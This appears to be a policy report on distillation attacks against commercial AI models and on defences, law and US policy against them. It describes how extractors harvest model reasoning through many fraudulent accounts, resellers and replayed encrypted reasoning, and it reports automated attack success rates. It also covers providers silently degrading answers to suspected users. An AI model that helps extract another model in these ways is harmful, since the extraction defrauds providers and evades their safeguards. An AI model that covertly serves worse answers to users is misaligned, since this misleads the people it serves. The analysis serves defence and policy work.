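The Tribune reports that, besides acting against the accounts in the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and closed the route for replaying another user's encrypted reasoning. OpenAI also added checks that withhold an answer if it seems to be leaking reasoning. In the newer system O'Shei describes, classifiers also scan what the model sends to outside tools, and editing an earlier message removes the reasoning that followed it.

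OpenAI then tested its defences with automated attacks from six models that adapted to the responses they received. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the success rates for extracting reasoning from an earlier request, and Asianet Newsable gives the rates for the current request. The table also shows the average cost of one success, assuming every attempt costs six cents whether or not it succeeds.

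| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Cost of a success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 11 cents, $30 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 26 cents, $6.67 |

At $6.67 each, 800,000 reasoning traces would cost about $5.3 million, close to DeepSeek's published training cost. But $6.67 is an average over many attacks. A real extractor that finds a working prompt will keep using it until the provider notices, and will pay much less. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on attacks its own team could produce.

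Anthropic says in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from its live platform than before. This measure is more useful than a count of banned accounts, but it includes only the extraction Anthropic recognises. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure doesn't show whether the attackers gave up or moved to other providers.

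Even a large reduction can leave enough to train on. If the same cut had applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, it would have left the equivalent of 1.5 million to 15 million, still more than the 800,000 examples used to train the smaller models distilled from R1. Anthropic sometimes bans the accounts less than two hours after an operation starts, but at Alibaba's peak rate, two hours would be enough for 250,000 exchanges.

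The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic through these measures. A trillion tokens would sell for $10 million to $50 million at OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, though a provider would never collect the part charged to stolen cards.

### Altering the answers

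The US agencies also want providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider could shorten the reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes or vary the style. It could also switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. A person who asks one question may hardly notice, but a student model trained on thousands of these inconsistent answers should learn less.

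The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that outputs reveal less about the underlying information. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* reports that Google said in September it had successfully used countermeasures to make harvested answers less useful. Some of the coordinated campaigns it faced exceeded 100 million prompts.

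Providers keep the defence secret to stop extractors from learning what triggered it. If a provider openly refuses a request, the extractor can change the wording or the account and try again. If the provider quietly returns a slightly worse answer instead, the extractor may keep paying for bad data and train on it.

A customer wrongly suspected of extraction is in the same position. A hospital could pay for a leading model and get a weaker one, or a researcher could publish safety test results based on answers the provider had deliberately changed. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes, but the provider has to know who they are, and researchers who run a standard test from several accounts can look just like extractors.

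Anthropic faced this problem in June, when it launched Fable 5. If Fable's safeguards detected distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered and Anthropic told the user. For requests about developing leading AI models, Anthropic reduced Fable's effectiveness without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days.

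*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, argues that users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the provider loses the information it needs to correct them and much of its incentive to do so. Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and can therefore be narrower. In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that the visible version might catch more harmless requests. Both points also apply to distillation, where a hidden safeguard may affect fewer honest customers, but those it does affect can't complain because they don't know about it.

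Extractors may also notice the changes through the quality checks that the NSA, CISA and FBI describe, though the agencies don't say how often those checks succeed. Small changes are hard to detect but may do little harm to the student model. Changes large enough to spoil the data are easier to detect and do more harm to an honest customer. Refusing openly or visibly switching to a weaker model seems better unless the provider is nearly certain that the account belongs to an extractor.

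### Proof of work

A provider can also make customers spend computing power on each query. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022), the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. It has to find a number that, when hashed with the puzzle, gives a result starting with a required number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected number of guesses, but the provider can check the solution in one step.

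The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much information the queries reveal. This is estimated with a group of models, each trained on a separate part of the data. If the models agree strongly on an answer, it reveals little about any one part, and the puzzle is easy. In tests on image classifiers, the puzzles made extraction take up to 100 times as much computing effort, while ordinary users' effort at most doubled.

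If a puzzle's difficulty depended only on the query, using more accounts would not change it. If the difficulty rose with an account's history, an extractor could keep the puzzles easy by splitting queries across accounts. The larger problem for language models is that puzzles are cheap compared with the answers. Suppose an exchange takes ten seconds and the puzzle makes it take 100 times as long. At two cents an hour for a processor core, the extra work would add about half a cent to a six-cent exchange, or roughly $89,000 across the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report. An extractor could offset the delay by solving thousands of puzzles at once, but an honest user whose wait doubled would have a slower product.

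According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has raised the price of extraction more directly since 24 September by charging for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. It charges only where it estimates its filters' error rate at below 0.1%. Honest customers should therefore rarely pay for a blocked request, but an extractor testing thousands of prompts would pay for nearly all its failures. The charge will deter only extractors who pay their own bills, because the owner of a stolen API key is charged for the thief's failures too.

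### Answers that cannot be pooled

Dubiński and colleagues (2023) designed *Bucks for Buckets*, or B4B, with multiple accounts in mind. It protects encoders, which are models that turn an image or other input into a list of numbers for use in other software. An honest customer usually has one task, such as sorting product photos, so its results cluster in a few regions of the space of possible outputs. Someone copying the whole encoder needs results from all over that space. B4B divides the space into buckets, counts how many each customer has reached, and adds more noise to the results as the count rises.

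An extractor could use many accounts and keep each one to a few buckets. B4B therefore also transforms each account's results differently, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers. Honest customers can work with their own version, but an extractor can't directly combine results from two accounts. It has to send the same inputs through both and work out the conversion, which uses up queries and introduces errors. In the researchers' tests, B4B made stolen copies much worse while leaving the encoder useful to honest customers. *ADAGE* (2025) applies the first half of B4B's approach to models of networks, such as links between people. It strengthens the defence as a customer's queries reach more of the network's communities.

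This is the only one of these designs that directly targets the benefit of having more accounts, but it doesn't carry over well to text. A provider can shuffle a list of numbers, but customers have to be able to read an English answer, and a student model can learn from any answer a person can read. An extractor after one narrow skill would also reach few buckets, while an honest general-purpose chatbot would reach many. Encrypted reasoning that only one account can use comes closest to B4B's second half, and it works because customers never need to read it.

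### Zhipu's change of target

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu set out to copy American models' hacking skills. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers built practice challenges from public records of software flaws, then tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks are stronger than those of Anthropic's older models, and they degraded Zhipu's results until the company gave up.

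Zhipu then collected solutions from another American laboratory's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The Fable safeguards worked well enough to make another target more attractive. But they were built to refuse dangerous requests and would do much less to protect skills such as writing ordinary software.

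Zhipu still got some of what it wanted. The Tribune reports that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable publicly downloadable model yet. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that capability came from distillation, or how much better the model would have been with Fable's answers. If those answers would have improved the model further, Fable's safeguards prevented only that further improvement.

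Extractors can also move between versions and platforms. Preserved thinking does not cover Opus 4.6, although Anthropic now stops some older models from reading newer models' reasoning. At the end of September, OpenAI had yet to protect the partner-hosted versions of its models as well as its own. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or weaken the resulting models. Zhipu's response fits that argument, since it switched teacher models and kept distilling.

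## Can companies and governments close the gaps between platforms?

Companies and governments can close some of the gaps. Model developers, clouds and aggregators can find a campaign split across platforms by comparing what each has seen, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do so. Privacy law, promises to customers and fear of antitrust liability limit what they share. The US government has mostly offered encouragement. The binding measures it took in November 2026 restrict chips and computing power rather than queries, and the main US bill on distillation had not become law by the middle of that month.

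### What a combined count reveals

The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. Moonshot's first reported campaign did this on a smaller scale, using several types of account and several routes to Claude. Anthropic said this made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

Suppose four platforms each normally receive 10 requests a day built on one prompt template, and a campaign adds 12 a day on each, raising each platform's count to 22. If customers act independently, a count that high occurs by chance on about one day in 1,400, so a platform tracking a million templates would get about 700 false alarms a day. If the four platforms pool their counts, the total rises from 40 to 88, which would happen by chance less than once in ten billion days. Tracking a million templates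 together, they would get less than one false alarm in 25 years.

When k similar platforms pool their counts, an extraction campaign's contribution grows by a factor of k but random variation grows only by a factor of √k, so the campaign stands out √k times as clearly. The gain is smaller if honest traffic rises on all the platforms at once.

Pooling also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a developer and its partners ban anyone it flags, the developer loses access to several leading models at once. Partners can avoid this by treating a shared flag as a reason to check their own records.

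### Who holds the evidence

CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds: what the customer asks, who the customer is, where the connection comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. Developers and cloud companies can see all four, but only on their own platforms. Aggregators don't have to tell a model's developer which customer sent a request. If an extractor runs its own routing software, the developer has no third party to ask.

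The companies also have different incentives to look for extraction. A developer loses if a rival copies its model. A cloud company loses less because it can sell any developer's models, and the big American clouds also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Aggregators earn more when traffic grows, though CNAS thinks their dependence on American models gives them a reason to cooperate. OpenRouter has an optional setting that sends requests only to models whose makers permit distillation, which helps honest customers follow the rules but doesn't stop others from breaking them.

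CNAS proposes that the companies exchange account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashes of suspicious prompts, but not the prompts themselves. It takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove copies. Hashes work less well for reworded prompts than for terrorist videos, which often circulate unchanged, but they would catch a fixed instruction like the one Alibaba's software added to each request. Sharing embeddings would catch more but would be worse for customers' privacy.

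### What the law allows

Competitors who exchange information about their customers could use it to divide a market or fix prices, which antitrust law forbids. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. AI companies already share some information about distillation under that act, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). But Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, had heard privately that the companies' lawyers advise them to limit this sharing.

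The lawyers' caution is understandable. Extraction campaigns misuse a commercial service, usually without malware or a break-in, so CNAS thinks they fit poorly into rules written for hacking. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow sharing would probably survive in court, but a court would have to weigh its benefits against any harm to competition in each case. A company can't know the result in advance. Toner, CNAS and Just Security all want the government to issue guidance on distillation like its 2014 statement. Just Security also wants a permanent exemption in law, perhaps as part of renewing the 2015 act, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

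In the autumn, AI companies asked for a much broader antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing details of fraudulent accounts should need much less legal protection than agreeing to delay products, but the companies may find it harder to win support for either while both requests are under discussion.

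Privacy law also complicates sharing, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. The Act makes an exception for protecting "the rights or property of the provider", and CNAS says it is unsettled whether that covers sharing across an industry. The wording seems to fit a company reporting a campaign against its own model better than one passing on signs of a campaign against a rival's model.

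Contracts can limit information sharing more than antitrust law does. AWS promises to keep Bedrock prompts and answers from model developers, and no antitrust guidance would override that promise. AWS might still be able to share account details without breaking it.

### What the companies exchange now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The information about threats can include the names of suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave.

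By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the other two declined to comment. Bloomberg reported the same month that uncertainty about antitrust was limiting the exchange of information. In June, CNAS noted that xAI, which develops Grok, was not a member, and urged the Forum to let aggregators join to help detect distillation. Without aggregators, the Forum can compare what its members see but often can't identify who sent a request through a third-party service.

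Government agencies may know things the companies can't, such as who owns a reseller or which laboratory hired it. Toner describes small voluntary programmes at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for exchanging such information, and recommends expanding them. CNAS adds that few people at AI companies have security clearances, so the NSA would need to remove secret material from most of what it shared.

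### The least protected provider

OpenAI has argued that one company's defences are not enough, because extractors will go to the least protected provider. But extractors also care about the quality of the answers. If Claude's answers are worth twice as much for training as another model's, an extractor has reason to stay with Claude until its answers cost more than twice as much to collect.

Zhipu's switch away from Fable fits OpenAI's argument, and Moonshot may have done something similar. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to extract from, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person added that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made their models attractive sources, so Moonshot may have chosen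 them as much for their better answers as for their weaker defences.

The same person also said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's development. Another said the safeguards were part of the reason Zhipu had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November as planned. If these anonymous accounts are right, two companies' defences had an effect even though extractors could move to other providers. Protecting the remaining providers would add to that effect, but a company's defences are worth having even before its rivals act.

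The delays are also evidence in the dispute over how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. The US agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development, while Toner thought in April that it was unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up. A laboratory that did not need answers from American models would be unlikely to miss a release for lack of them. But Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, so it could make some progress under the tighter safeguards.

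### What Washington has done

Michael Kratsios sent the memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026. In it, the administration promises to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. The administration also says it will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo names no companies. The memo guides the government's own work and does not penalise anyone or give companies legal protection for sharing information.

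Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called these steps reasonable but too weak to stop the laboratories, and noted that the memo did not mention tighter chip controls. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. China's embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

The table gives the latest reported status of the main US measures.

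| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April 2026 | Promises information and help with coordination |
| Advisory AA26-251A | Issued September 2026, not binding | Recommends that developers, clouds and aggregators compare activity |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Passed a House committee on 22 April; not law by mid-November | Would list extractors publicly and authorise sanctions |
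| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Bill that CNAS urged Congress to enact in June | Would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology, including through AI APIs |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | House bill announced in October | Would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance |
| Overseas computing rule | In force since 19 November | Requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips |
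| Blacklisting of Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary | Imposed in November | Restricts Apex's purchases of AI chips and other technology |

The computing rule partly addresses Uren's complaint. It covers data centres outside the United States with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A laboratory needs computing power to train on Claude's answers, so the rule can hinder that training even though it does not limit how many questions anyone may ask. Reuters reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing.

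H.R. 8283 addresses distillation directly. Within 180 days of its passage, the executive branch would have to determine which companies had extracted American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would then report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years. The report would have to cover distillation's role in each laboratory's work, which is one of the largest gaps in the public evidence.

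An interagency committee would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could also freeze a company's American property but would not have to. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 15 November.

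The AI Cyber Defense Act would require less. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of ideas among developers of open models (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). That definition could also help the other efforts, because companies need to agree on what they are looking for before they can combine their counts.

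### Would a blacklist stop the queries?

Zhipu's record suggests that blacklisting alone would not close the gaps between platforms. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The campaign against Claude that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu came about 17 months later.

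CNAS points out that the Commerce Department does not treat answering API requests as supplying a controlled item, so listing a company may not forbid American companies from answering its requests. CNAS wants the president to close this gap with an emergency order that bars Americans from providing AI services to named companies, and it wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

Even a complete ban would have the same weakness as a rate limit, because the provider would still have to know whom it was serving. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese laboratories, but they get in under other names. Sanctions would have to work mainly by threatening access to other things the laboratories want, such as chips, foreign customers and investment.

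Those threats are risky to carry out. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Full sanctions could also disrupt American firms that have built products on Chinese open models, and cloud companies would have to screen more customers. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek before President Trump's May meeting with Xi Jinping to avoid raising tensions. The department said it listed Apex in November because of the risk of chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips.

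CNAS would start with the resellers and impose full sanctions on laboratories only if the extraction continued. Resellers are easier than laboratories to punish without a diplomatic crisis, but they are also easier to replace. One transfer station lists the cost of bans as an ordinary operating expense.

Companies can take some resellers to court. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. People used the service to make deepfake images. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. According to Just Security, charges of unauthorised access may fit extraction better than trade-secret charges, because the extractors used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Under either charge, American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants from China to trial.

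### Companies that trained on other people's work

Many critics find the laboratories' complaints hypocritical, since American AI companies trained their own models on material from the internet without asking. Authors, artists and media organisations are suing several of them. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, while the extractors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and are beyond those courts' reach. It also argues that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities from China's military, however the companies got their data.

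The reply is strong where the evidence shows fraud, because opening accounts with stolen cards is different from reading a public web page. It is much weaker where the only complaint is that somebody broke the terms of service, because AI companies may have broken many websites' terms when they collected their own data.

Critics say H.R. 8283, a bill before Congress, relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time, according to the Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This narrower version would still cover most of the conduct Anthropic describes, but not a start-up that used its own name and trained on a few thousand answers. SenseTime's alleged purchase of transcripts might not be covered either, unless the bill included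 buyers who knew how the seller had obtained them.

The same critics want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the bill's list, so that the government does not simply repeat the AI companies' accusations. The date errors in AA26-251A make this a reasonable request. The government may also have to defend its lists in court. In late October, a federal judge ruled for Alibaba in its challenge to a Pentagon list of companies said to support China's military, and blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

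### Lawful users and the grey market

Toner warned senators that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate customers. Measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, she said, if they made American products harder to sell or took staff away from detecting cyberattacks. She favours steps that help against several kinds of misuse, such as sharing information about threats. Sharing records of fraudulent accounts is one such step, because scammers and hackers use such accounts too.

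Stricter checks could also send more customers to resellers, because people who fail or refuse an identity check can buy access there instead. Most of the existing demand has another cause, since the buyers Qian describes are largely people in China, whom the companies do not serve at all.

That would make extraction harder to find. In the earlier example of a mixed network, extractors sent 10% of the requests. If the ordinary traffic doubled, their share would fall to about 5%, and Liu, Guo and Dong's detector missed far more batches at that level. A provider that checks only accounts with several warning signs would push fewer honest customers into those networks than one that demands documents from everybody.
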